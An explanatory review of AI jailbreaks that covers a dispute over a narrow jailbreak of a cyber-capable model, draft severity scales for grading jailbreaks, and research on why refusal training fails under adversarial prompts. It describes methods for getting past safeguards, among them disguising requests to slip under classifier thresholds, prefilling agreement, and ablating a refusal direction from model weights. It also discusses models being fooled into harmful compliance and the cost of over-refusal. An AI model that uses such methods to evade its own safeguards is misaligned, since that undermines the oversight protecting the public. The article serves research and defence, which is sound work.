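The second worry would have been more reasonable. The model was three days old, and Anthropic rated the underlying system above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. A technique that gets such a model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the flaws in the report. A better test would apply the same technique to code with flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the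 technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos 5. That claim may rest on such a test, but the announcement doesn't describe one.

Anthropic also disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said the same standard would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. That prediction seems right, since every safeguard in use has narrow jailbreaks. Browser makers don't withdraw a browser each time someone finds a flaw, but they do grade flaws, and they respond to a minor one very differently from one that lets any website take over a computer. In June 2026 neither AI companies nor governments had an agreed way to grade jailbreaks. The US lifted the export controls on Fable 5 without establishing one, and The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that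 questions remained about how anyone would assess the next case.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic calls the Amazon technique minor because it believes the technique only got past the block on requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless. In the paper-aeroplane example, the company might set its classifier to also block questions about paper birds and kites. A customer who tricks the system into explaining how to fold a crane has got past the classifier, but he still can't make an aeroplane.

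The margin makes jailbreaks harder because disguises are imperfect. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks, and dangerous requests usually score above 0.8. An attacker rewords a request to lower its score from 0.85 to 0.65. This gets past a developer who blocks everything above 0.7, but if the developer blocks everything above 0.4, the attacker needs a much better disguise. A technique that makes a dangerous request look entirely innocent would work however wide the margin is.

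Widening the margin also blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose people send a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them are malicious. The developer lowers the cut-off, which stops 30 more malicious requests a day but also blocks another 1% of the legitimate ones, or about 10,000. That is more than 300 legitimate requests blocked for every additional malicious one stopped. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the 30 could have done. The figures are invented, but the imbalance is typical of any search for rare events, and it explains why a developer can't keep widening the margin until no malicious request gets through.

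Anthropic says it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch and expected this to frustrate users, and many did complain. It says the improved classifier that followed the Amazon report blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published no figure for this increase, so outsiders can't weigh it against the benefit.

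The fix may not have taken anything away from attackers. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could do everything in the Amazon report when Anthropic tested it. This fits Anthropic's stated aim of withholding only the dangerous abilities that set Fable 5 apart. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the fix mostly restored the margin, and it interrupted programmers' work more often.

It is also unclear whether the exploit code fell within the margin. Anthropic called the behaviour routine defensive work, but it lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic could reply that an exploit which Haiku 4.5 can also write adds no risk, and it said in its announcement that a minor jailbreak may sometimes reach "ambiguously harmful behavior". But this leaves the developer to decide after the event whether a jailbreak stayed within the margin.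 The argument would be more convincing if outsiders could see in advance where the margin ends. Anthropic published its detailed list only after the dispute, so it should be easier to hold the company to it next time.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5, it proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks as a counterpart to CVSS, which the software industry uses to score vulnerabilities. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

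The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak's level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
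- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0. SecurityBrief UK describes a middle case, in which standard red-teaming would find the technique.

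The first and third scores are easy to confuse, because both concern skill. Capability gain measures how much hacking skill the model adds to the attacker's own, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the jailbreak requires. If an attacker needs a long and delicate series of prompts to get an expert-quality exploit, the jailbreak scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Capability gain is smaller when the output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model produces fifty supposed flaws, of which only three are real, and only an expert can tell which three, the attacker still needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

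Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. It intends the levels to be exponential, so that each is several times more serious than the one below. If one point on any score stands for, say, a threefold increase in danger, then adding points is the same as multiplying the dangers, and one extra point on each of two scores means a ninefold increase. Multiplying is appropriate because a jailbreak that is twice as useful to an attacker and available to twice as many attackers seems about four times as dangerous. Addition can't represent a factor of zero, so Anthropic has a separate rule for that case. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

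Reviewers can raise the provisional level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of grounds for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something severe, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the weakness soon; or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others that are still open. The ban on lowering the level is useful because the company doing the grading will often have a product to protect. But it limits only the final adjustment. The same company also assigns the four scores, so it could still get a lower level by judging the capability gain to be small.

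Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirmed the severity.

### Scoring one jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a piece of software called Log4j that many Java programs use to keep records of their activity. It became public in December 2021, and it let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw, either in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it, or today. Applying the published rules to the two dates gives:

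| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because the attacker has no other way to find the flaw | 0, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0 if the technique finds only this flaw, higher if it finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on how much skilled prompting the technique needs | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | Not scored |
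| Result | The sum sets a floor, and reviewers could raise it because the flaw is new, critical and in widely used software | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in both cases, and the level falls only because the alternatives have improved. The rule against lowering a score applies only within a single assessment, so a later one can give a lower level based on the tools available then.

The principle is harder to apply now than the example suggests, because Log4Shell has become public since 2021 and the tools for finding flaws like it have improved. A present-day model could name Log4Shell because it had read about it, which would be harmless. If it instead worked out the flaw from the code alone, it could perhaps find similar flaws that nobody knows about, and the jailbreak would deserve a high score for that ability. An assessor can't distinguish the two cases from the output alone,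 and would have to try the jailbreak on code with unpublished flaws.

The same consideration applies to Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests were right, weaker models could do everything the Amazon technique elicited, so the technique scores zero or close to it for capability gain. However, that score covers only one set of flaws in one codebase.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cybersecurity. Kumari's *Explained* lists its four factors as capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. These closely match Anthropic's four. The Forum calls the framework an initial release, plans to test it on different jailbreaks, and invited public comments until December 21.

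The two scales combine their scores differently. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the Forum scores each factor from 0 to 3 and uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with a small but non-zero gain can still collect points for being broad, easy and public. A well-known trick could therefore score fairly high even if it helps beginners only slightly more than a textbook would. The Forum's ceiling prevents this, and its floor keeps a truly dangerous technique from getting a low rating because it is obscure and hard to use. That seems like an improvement, though it makes the rating depend more on capability gain, which is the hardest of the four factors to measure.

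Both scales depend on judgements about what attackers could do anyway, and both come from the companies whose products they grade. Other approaches avoid the first of these problems. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme for AI flaws, leaves added danger out of its formula and measures how widely a technique works:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

Here V is the share of AI vendors whose models the technique breaks, M is the share of models, R is the share of forbidden subjects it can be adapted to, and F is the average fidelity of the output. 0DIN's example technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, and scores 6.95. If it worked on only one model from one vendor, with R and F unchanged, the score would fall to 5.05.

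0DIN rates a jailbreak as more serious if it also works on other companies' models. On Anthropic's scale, the same fact can make it less serious, because an attacker who can get the answer from several other models gains little from one more. The ratings differ because 0DIN's formula measures how powerful the technique is, which matters to someone trying to find out why models fail, while Anthropic's measures how much worse off the world is because one particular model failed.

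Kumari reports a third view, from Microsoft, that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access or set off automated actions, and not by the technique alone. By this standard, a jailbreak of a chatbot on a shop's website is much less serious than the same jailbreak of an assistant that can read customer records. This is sensible advice for a business that connects a model to its own systems. It helps less when the harm comes from the answer itself, because the consequences then appear elsewhere, perhaps months later.

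### Is it fair to compare a model with its rivals?

The case for a relative baseline is that it tracks added risk. If a free scanner finds a flaw in seconds, a model that refuses to find it protects nobody and hinders people trying to fix it. Anthropic argues that when many widely available models can find a vulnerability, it is better for Fable 5 to find and fix it too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders, since many cyber capabilities are inherently dual-use. A relative baseline also gives governments a reason not to pull a product over a jailbreak that adds no risk.

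However, it can make a weak safeguard look acceptable because everyone else's is weak too. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and the same simple trick works on all of them. An assessor looking at any one company would find that its jailbreak adds nothing, because an attacker could use any of the other four models. All five companies therefore get a score of zero and have no reason to fix the problem, even though attackers would lose the capability altogether if all five fixed it.

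In July 2026 FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Adam Gleave runs, measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably. It counted a technique as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those two above $14,200. FAR.AI used a basic set of attacks built from publicly documented techniques, so the results don't show how well the two stronger models would resist a skilled team.

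FAR.AI's results give some independent support to Anthropic's claim that Fable 5's problems were narrow. They also make both severity scales harder to apply, because it is unclear whether a jailbroken Grok 4.5 counts as an existing tool. If it does, a Fable 5 jailbreak that unlocks only what any attacker can already get from Grok 4.5 for $58 scores close to zero. If it doesn't, the score exaggerates what attackers gain in practice, since, as FAR.AI points out, someone refused by one model can switch to another.

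The right baseline depends on the purpose of the score. A government that wants to know whether a jailbreak has made an attack more likely should count every tool attackers can use, including badly defended rival models. A customer or regulator who wants to know whether a company has done its job should leave those rival models out. One number can't serve both purposes, and a company under pressure will prefer the baseline that gives the lower score.

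Anthropic's argument in the Fable 5 case holds up fairly well against this objection. One of the models Anthropic named, Kimi K2.7, belongs to a family that Moonshot AI releases with downloadable weights. If anyone can download a model that finds the same flaws, no company could take that ability away from attackers by improving its own safeguards. The argument would have been much weaker if it had relied only on hosted models like GPT-5.5, whose developers could still have tightened their safeguards.

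Relative scores can also fall for bad reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built a simulated network called Zero Energy with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A jailbreak that removed those safeguards from either model would give an attacker a capability that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't provide, and should get a very high score for capability gain.

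If another company released an equally capable model with almost no protection a year later, the same jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra would drop to CJS-0, as Log4Shell does, because attackers could get everything it offers elsewhere. The new score would correctly describe the harm that this one jailbreak adds. But it would have fallen because the world had become more dangerous, so a run of low scores would not be evidence that AI safeguards were improving.

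Attackers can also combine models, so comparing single answers is misleading. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a vulnerability. An attacker might therefore use a jailbroken Fable 5 only to find an obscure flaw, then ask an unprotected model to write the exploit. Each model's contribution would look modest, because Fable 5 produced no exploit and the second model worked from a description, but the attack would have been impossible without the jailbreak. Assessors could instead compare whole attacks with and without the jailbroken model, though that takes far more work than checking whether Haiku 4.5 gives the same answer.

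The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, called the choice of baseline an open question in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) and suggested that companies might benefit from harmonising their practices. A company could publish two scores for capability gain. The first would compare the jailbroken model only with tools that nobody can withdraw, such as public scanners and downloadable models. The second would compare it with everything an attacker could use, including other companies' hosted models. If the first score were high and the second low, readers would know that the low score depended on rivals' failure to safeguard their own models.

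A company can also be compared with its better-defended rivals. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which defines a set of attacks that any leading model should withstand. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* describes the standard as deliberately modest, and meeting it doesn't make a model secure. But a model that fails can be broken with publicly documented techniques that other leading developers already defend against, so its maker can't claim that the whole industry has the same weakness.

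## Why does refusal training give way to adversarial prompts?

Developers have known about many kinds of jailbreak for years and have trained their models against them, yet published techniques still work on some leading models. Researchers proposed the main explanations in 2023 and 2024, and later experiments have confirmed some parts and corrected others. Most of these experiments used open-weight models with fewer than about 20 billion parameters, because researchers needed to look inside the models or retrain them, so the results may not carry over exactly to the leading hosted models.

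### Training that pulls in two directions

*Jailbroken* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. One is that the training objectives can conflict. Developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but they also penalise it for refusing harmless ones. Suppose the customer who wants to fold a paper aeroplane adds a harmless-looking instruction about how to word the answer, which the model can't follow if it refuses. Either response goes against part of its training, and sometimes the tendency to follow instructions is stronger.

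The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more languages, formats and subjects than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse. It may reliably decline to explain the folds in English and then explain them in a language that the safety examples left out. More safety data should narrow this gap, but a more capable model also understands more unusual forms of a request. Extra data helps less with competing objectives, because the developer wants the model to keep following instructions.

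*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these two causes a prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several disguises.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly that training a defence against some attacks can do little to protect against others. The researchers took AlphaSteer, a defence that pushes a model's activations towards refusal, and added more families of attack to its training in stages. They graded the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0% to 100%. With only the first family in training, the answers to a second family, AutoDAN, scored 36%. Adding AutoDAN to the training cut that to 2%,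 and adding a third family, GPTFuzz, cut the score for GPTFuzz from 24% to 4%. Over these three stages, the score for PAIR, which wasn't yet in the training, fell only from 38% to 36%. It dropped to 8% once the training covered all six families in the test.

### The first few words

A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training often has most of its effect on the first few tokens. An answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, but if it opens with agreement, the model will most likely continue as it learned to in pretraining and give the instructions the user asked for.

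Suppose a model responds to forbidden requests by opening with an apology 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time it opens with agreement, and then it completes the harmful answer in nine cases out of ten. Under ordinary use, it gives harmful help less than 1% of the time. An attacker who can make it open with agreement raises that to 90%, even though the rest of the model is unchanged. These invented figures show how a model can look very safe in ordinary tests and still rarely refuse once it has started to agree.

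Qi and colleagues, who worked with Gemma and Llama 2 models, proposed protecting the early tokens during any further training. They also noted that safety training could be shallow in other ways.

Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the usual training methods and that developers can reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training had suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. In all three models tested, staged training produced about three times as much total suppression as standard training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. The models also better resisted attacks that supply the start of the answer.

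*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations can still show that an answer is harmful well after the answer has begun. Partway through an answer, the experimenters inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's activations there. These activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly as the answer got longer. The answer's own tokens gave a much weaker signal. So the model has information it could use to stop, but ordinary training doesn't reliably teach it to use that information.

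### A direction for refusal

At each layer of a model, the activations for a token are a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for a direction in that space that corresponds to refusal. They took the average activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones:

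r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

They then removed the direction r from the activations at every layer, and chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly lost the ability to refuse. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. In these tests, the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Anyone with the weights can make such a change, which helps explain why safety training does so little to protect open-weight models. A customer of a hosted model can't edit its activations directly, but a prompt that moves them far enough along this direction could have a similar effect.

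Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found that changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, can make the same attack much more or less successful. They tested seven models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, and had nothing to do with safety. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked rose from 2% to 58%. In another, it fell from 54% to 2%. The position of the model's activations along a refusal-related direction strongly predicted whether an attack would succeed.

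A personality that helped an attack on one model could hinder it on another, so none was safe or unsafe in general. Without a jailbreak, the models refused every harmful request under all the personalities. The models are old, and newer ones may be less affected by personality. Still, a developer who tests a model only with its default instructions could miss a serious weakness.

Other researchers have found that a single direction does not fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for whether a request is harmful and a separate one for whether the model refuses. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still internally represents the request as harmful.

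*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 types of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability. Each type had its own direction in the model's activations, but pushing the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a core of refusal features that all the types share, with further features that shape each type's style. So Arditi and colleagues seem to have been right that a few internal features control much of refusal, but wrong that a single direction accounts for all of it.

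### The Purple Problem

A safeguard against harmful answers needs a definition of harm and a way to make the model follow it. When a jailbreak works, it is often unclear which of these failed. If a model describes a poison in a detective story, its developer may never have decided on a rule for fiction, or the model may have failed to follow a clear rule.

In 2024, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking with the Purple Problem* separated the problem of defining unsafe output from the problem of enforcing that definition. It used a deliberately trivial rule, under which an output is unsafe if it contains the word "purple". The rule is unambiguous, so any failure must lie in enforcement. Every existing fine-tuning and input-based defence the researchers tested failed under adaptive attack as the attacker's computing power increased. The researchers doubt that methods that can't enforce this rule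 will enforce a more complicated one.

Even "purple" is slightly ambiguous. Some responses in the full version of the paper spell the word in an odd mixture of capitals, and someone has to decide whether those count. A program can then apply that decision without error.

Such a program would also solve the Purple Problem, because it could search each answer for the word and block any answer containing it. The study's result applies to defences that retrain the model or alter its input. Harmful help has no such exact check, so a developer who enforces the rule outside the model still has to define what counts as harmful. If the developer relies on the model's training instead, the model may still break the rule, even if the policy is made clearer.

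The result dates from 2024, but Nasr and colleagues' success against twelve published defences a year later is consistent with it. The 2024 result also suggests that models' difficulty with ethics isn't the only reason jailbreaks work, since avoiding a colour word requires no moral judgement.

### Training against attacks and reasoning about rules

The most direct way to make refusal more robust is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to refuse the prompts that worked. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Howe and colleagues, which concluded that attackers gain more from extra computing power than defenders gain from spending it on adversarial training. The method can still help. Llama 3 8B, which appears to have had such training, resisted attacks much better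 than its general ability would predict, though Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the protection may be specific to the kinds of attack they used.

Another approach is to have the model reason about the rules before it answers, as OpenAI's deliberative alignment does. A model that works out what a request is for should be harder to fool with an unfamiliar disguise, and Panfilov and colleagues cite evidence that more reasoning reduces attack success. But the reasoning can also go wrong. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, review studies in which models correctly identified a request as harmful but gradually came to treat it as benign as they kept reasoning. In other studies, attackers manipulated the reasoning directly or made it so long that refusal weakened. Shah and colleagues take this as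 strong evidence that deliberative alignment isn't fully working.

Representation-level methods act on a model's activations. One of them, circuit breakers, retrains the model so that the activations behind harmful answers move to an unrelated part of the space. Chen and colleagues, who showed that AlphaSteer generalised badly, combined a representation-level defence with adversarial training. Their method needs no examples of real jailbreaks because it starts from the activations of a model that is refusing and searches for changes that would make it comply. A small neural network then learns to push the altered activations back towards refusal and to leave harmless requests alone. As the network improves, the search looks for changes that are harder to correct.

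This kept attack success mostly below 5% on six well-known families of attack, across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That is a clear improvement on AlphaSteer's results with families it wasn't trained on. Blocking known families is weaker evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who designs a prompt specifically to get past the new network.

### Teaching the same answer to a disguised request

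Most models already refuse a harmful request in its plain form. Consistency training builds on this by pairing each plain request with a disguised version and teaching the model to treat both alike. Three versions of the method differ in what they train the model to match.

- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) records the model's response to the plain request and trains it to give that response to the disguised one.
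- Activation consistency training (ACT) matches activations. It compares them at the last few tokens before the answer begins, which are the same for both prompts, and penalises the squared difference.
- On-policy consistency training (OPCT) lets the model write its own answer to the disguised request. A frozen copy that sees only the plain request then scores each token.

For OPCT, the score for a token is

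δ = ln(probability given the disguised request) − ln(probability in the frozen copy given the plain request)

Suppose the model gives an agreeable opening word a probability of 60% after the disguised request, while the frozen copy gives it 1% after the plain one. Then δ is ln 60, or about 4.1, and training pushes the model strongly away from that word. If the two probabilities are equal, δ is zero.

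Shah and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on five reasoning models, with about 100 pairs of harmful requests for each. The static attack used one prepared prompt per request. For the adaptive attack, they trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model against each defended target and gave it 40 attempts at each request. Before BCT or ACT training, the static attacks worked on 12% to 74% of requests and the adaptive attacks on 88% to 100%. The table shows the share of harmful requests on which each attack worked after that training, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

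| Model (parameters) | BCT, static | BCT, adaptive | ACT, static | ACT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 51% (41–61) | 36% (27–46) | 2% (1–8) | 14% (8–22) |
| Gemma 4 E4B (about 4 billion effective) | 14% (9–23) | 57% (53–61) | 11% (6–19) | 33% (29–37) |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 18% (12–27) | 30% (22–40) | 0% (0–4) | 0% (0–4) |
| Phi-4-reasoning (14 billion) | 0% (0–4) | 15% (9–24) | 1% (0–6) | 0% (0–4) |
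| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 0% (0–4) | 1% (0–6) | 5% (2–11) | 1% (0–6) |

On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT looked perfect against static attacks and then failed on 15% of requests against the adaptive attacker. ACT did better on most models, though a third of the requests still got through on Gemma. (The adaptive intervals for Gemma look too narrow for a test of about 100 requests, so that figure is less certain than it appears.)

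Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared BCT with OPCT using a nearly identical adaptive attacker. Their text gives conflicting figures for BCT, so these come from their detailed results:

| Model (parameters) | BCT, static | BCT, adaptive | OPCT, static | OPCT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 0% (0–4) | 17% (10–26) | 0% (0–4) | 0% (0–4) |
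| Qwen3 (8 billion) | 4% (2–10) | 12% (7–21) | 0% (0–4) | 1% (0–7) |
| GPT-OSS (20 billion) | 0% (0–4) | 0% (0–4) | 1% (0–6) | 0% (0–4) |

The two studies share authors, so they aren't independent. They also set different thresholds for a successful attack, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

These are impressive results for so little training data, but the adaptive attacker was probably weak. Against the smallest Qwen3 model with BCT, it succeeded on 36% of requests in 40 attempts, while the prepared prompts succeeded on 51% in one attempt. A competent attacker would have tried the prepared prompts first, and so could hardly have done worse than 51%. The attacker also learned from its successes, so it had little to learn from when a target refused almost everything. It started from examples of role-play and scenario attacks in the same style that the defences had trained on. An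 attacker with a different style might find gaps that neither study looked for.

Shah and colleagues' tests on prompt injection show how much a defense's measured performance can depend on the attack. On Qwen3 8B, ACT cut the success rate of static injections to 0.7% on one benchmark, but an adaptive attacker with eight attempts succeeded on 59% of the examples.

The training also made the models less capable. In Han and colleagues' study, BCT reduced successful attacks on GPT-OSS to zero, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 91% to 7%, which hardly makes it a usable defence. After OPCT, GPT-OSS still scored 88% on the same test. But OPCT cut Qwen3 8B's mathematics score from 81% to 59% and its science score from 57% to 38%, which is hard to reconcile with the "minimal" degradation in the paper's title. ACT lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by about 3 to 8 percentage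 points.

Consistency training also assumes that the disguise is irrelevant. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the model refuses, after OPCT training, to write a film scene in which a scammer tricks a victim. This is the intended result if the film is a pretext, but a real screenwriter would see it as over-refusal, and the training can't distinguish the two cases.

ACT seems to make refusal deeper. Shah and colleagues replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning from an undefended model that had decided to comply. The models with ACT still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of the models with BCT complied with the harmful request. On Qwen3 8B, the model with ACT refused all 82 test prompts even when the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer.

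Shah and colleagues found an internal direction that accounted for much of ACT's defence. Subtracting it made the two defended Qwen3 models comply again, but had only a partial effect on the other three models. ACT may have made refusal much harder to change with a prompt while leaving it easy to remove for anyone who has the weights.

### Do more capable models resist better?

If better reasoning makes a model harder to fool, jailbreaks might become rarer as models improve. Panfilov and colleagues tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training so they would cooperate, and used four attack methods that imitate human persuasion. An attack on a request counted as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

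More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets. Success depended mainly on the gap between the two. To calculate it, Panfilov and colleagues converted each test score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracted the target's value from the attacker's. Their median trend across targets was:

log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero and the formula predicts success on about 31% of requests. For a human attacker, Panfilov and colleagues assumed a fixed test score of 89.8%. Working through the formula for targets with different scores gives:

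| Target's score | Predicted success of the human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

On this basis, they forecast that human red-teaming will become less effective as models overtake people.

But attackers can use better models too. Suppose the best model an attacker can download scores 85% and the target scores 90%. The formula predicts success on about 17% of requests. If the downloadable model later improves to 95% and the target to 96.8%, the gap in log-odds stays the same, and so does the prediction. Defenders benefit from rising capability only if their models pull further ahead of the ones attackers can get. Existing products become easier to attack each time someone releases a stronger open model, as Panfilov and colleagues point out. The forecast, which assumes a fixed attacker, also doesn't cover a person who works with such a model.

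The forecast has other weaknesses. The four methods don't cover everything human attackers do, and people reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the test than with the scientific and technical parts, which may mean that persuasion matters more than general knowledge. A multiple-choice test is a crude measure of persuasion. Small differences near the top of the test's scale also change the prediction a lot, so the last row of the table deserves little confidence.

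Capability also doesn't determine robustness, so developers can't rely on models becoming harder to jailbreak as they become more capable. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than the trend predicts, probably because of heavy safety training, which also made the Llama 2 models refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the trend. In 2026, FAR.AI found hundredfold differences in the cost of jailbreaking leading models, which are also hard to explain by capability alone.

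### Do jailbreaks show that models have learned the wrong rule?

Some people see jailbreaks as evidence about whether training gives AI systems the values their developers intend. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an essay on a rationalist discussion forum, argues that jailbreaks count against "alignment by default", the optimistic view that a capable model will pick up ordinary human values from its training data, so developers should find it fairly easy to make it behave well.

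The essay considers only flagrant cases, such as a request for a nerve-agent recipe. No one rewarded models for answering such requests, so the training signal was correct. The models have read enough to recognise that people would disapprove, and the companies have strong reasons to fix the problem. Yet models have answered when someone changed the request's language, tense or file format. The essay concludes that they never learned the general rule against helping people cause serious harm, only narrower habits that gave the same results on the training examples. It calls this inner misalignment, meaning that a model behaves as intended in training but has learned something different from the intended goal.

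Readers objected in the comments that jailbreaks show only that alignment is imperfect, which leaves open how perfect it needs to be. They also objected that being fooled is different from having bad values. A kind person might give dangerous information to a stranger with a convincing story, and some jailbreaks use a story that would justify an answer if it were true. Such a story could hardly work on a model that had learned no moral distinctions.

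The second objection holds for some jailbreaks but not others. Translating a request into another language or using a string of gibberish doesn't give the model a false belief that would excuse an answer. Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions also supports the essay on this point, since in some jailbreaks the model still represents the request as harmful when it complies.

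A third commenter argued that a language model can play many characters and that calling the whole model aligned or misaligned makes no sense. On this view, some jailbreaks replace the well-behaved assistant with a different character and leave the assistant's values unchanged. The essay's author replied that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. If a prompt can easily replace the assistant, developers haven't made the assistant dominant enough.

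The essay also argues that jailbreaks are more than a failure of robustness, because models seem to recognise the rule they break. A failure of robustness would mean that a learned behaviour breaks down under deliberate attack whatever its content. The Purple Problem makes the robustness explanation more plausible than the essay allows, because models also fail to avoid a colour word under attack, and that failure doesn't suggest that they value purple.

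Jailbreaks therefore give good evidence that refusal training hasn't taught models a general rule, and much weaker evidence that the models have some other goal of their own. Attackers search for inputs on which the training fails, so a model with many jailbreaks may still behave well when nobody is attacking it. The models in Park and colleagues' study refused every undisguised harmful request. The consistency-training results suggest that, after about 100 examples, small models can extend a refusal to disguises they haven't seen, at least within one style of attack. Even a complete fix would prove little about alignment by default, as the essay points out, because success after years of trial and error wouldn't show that the problem had been easy.

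## How is the robustness of a safeguard measured?

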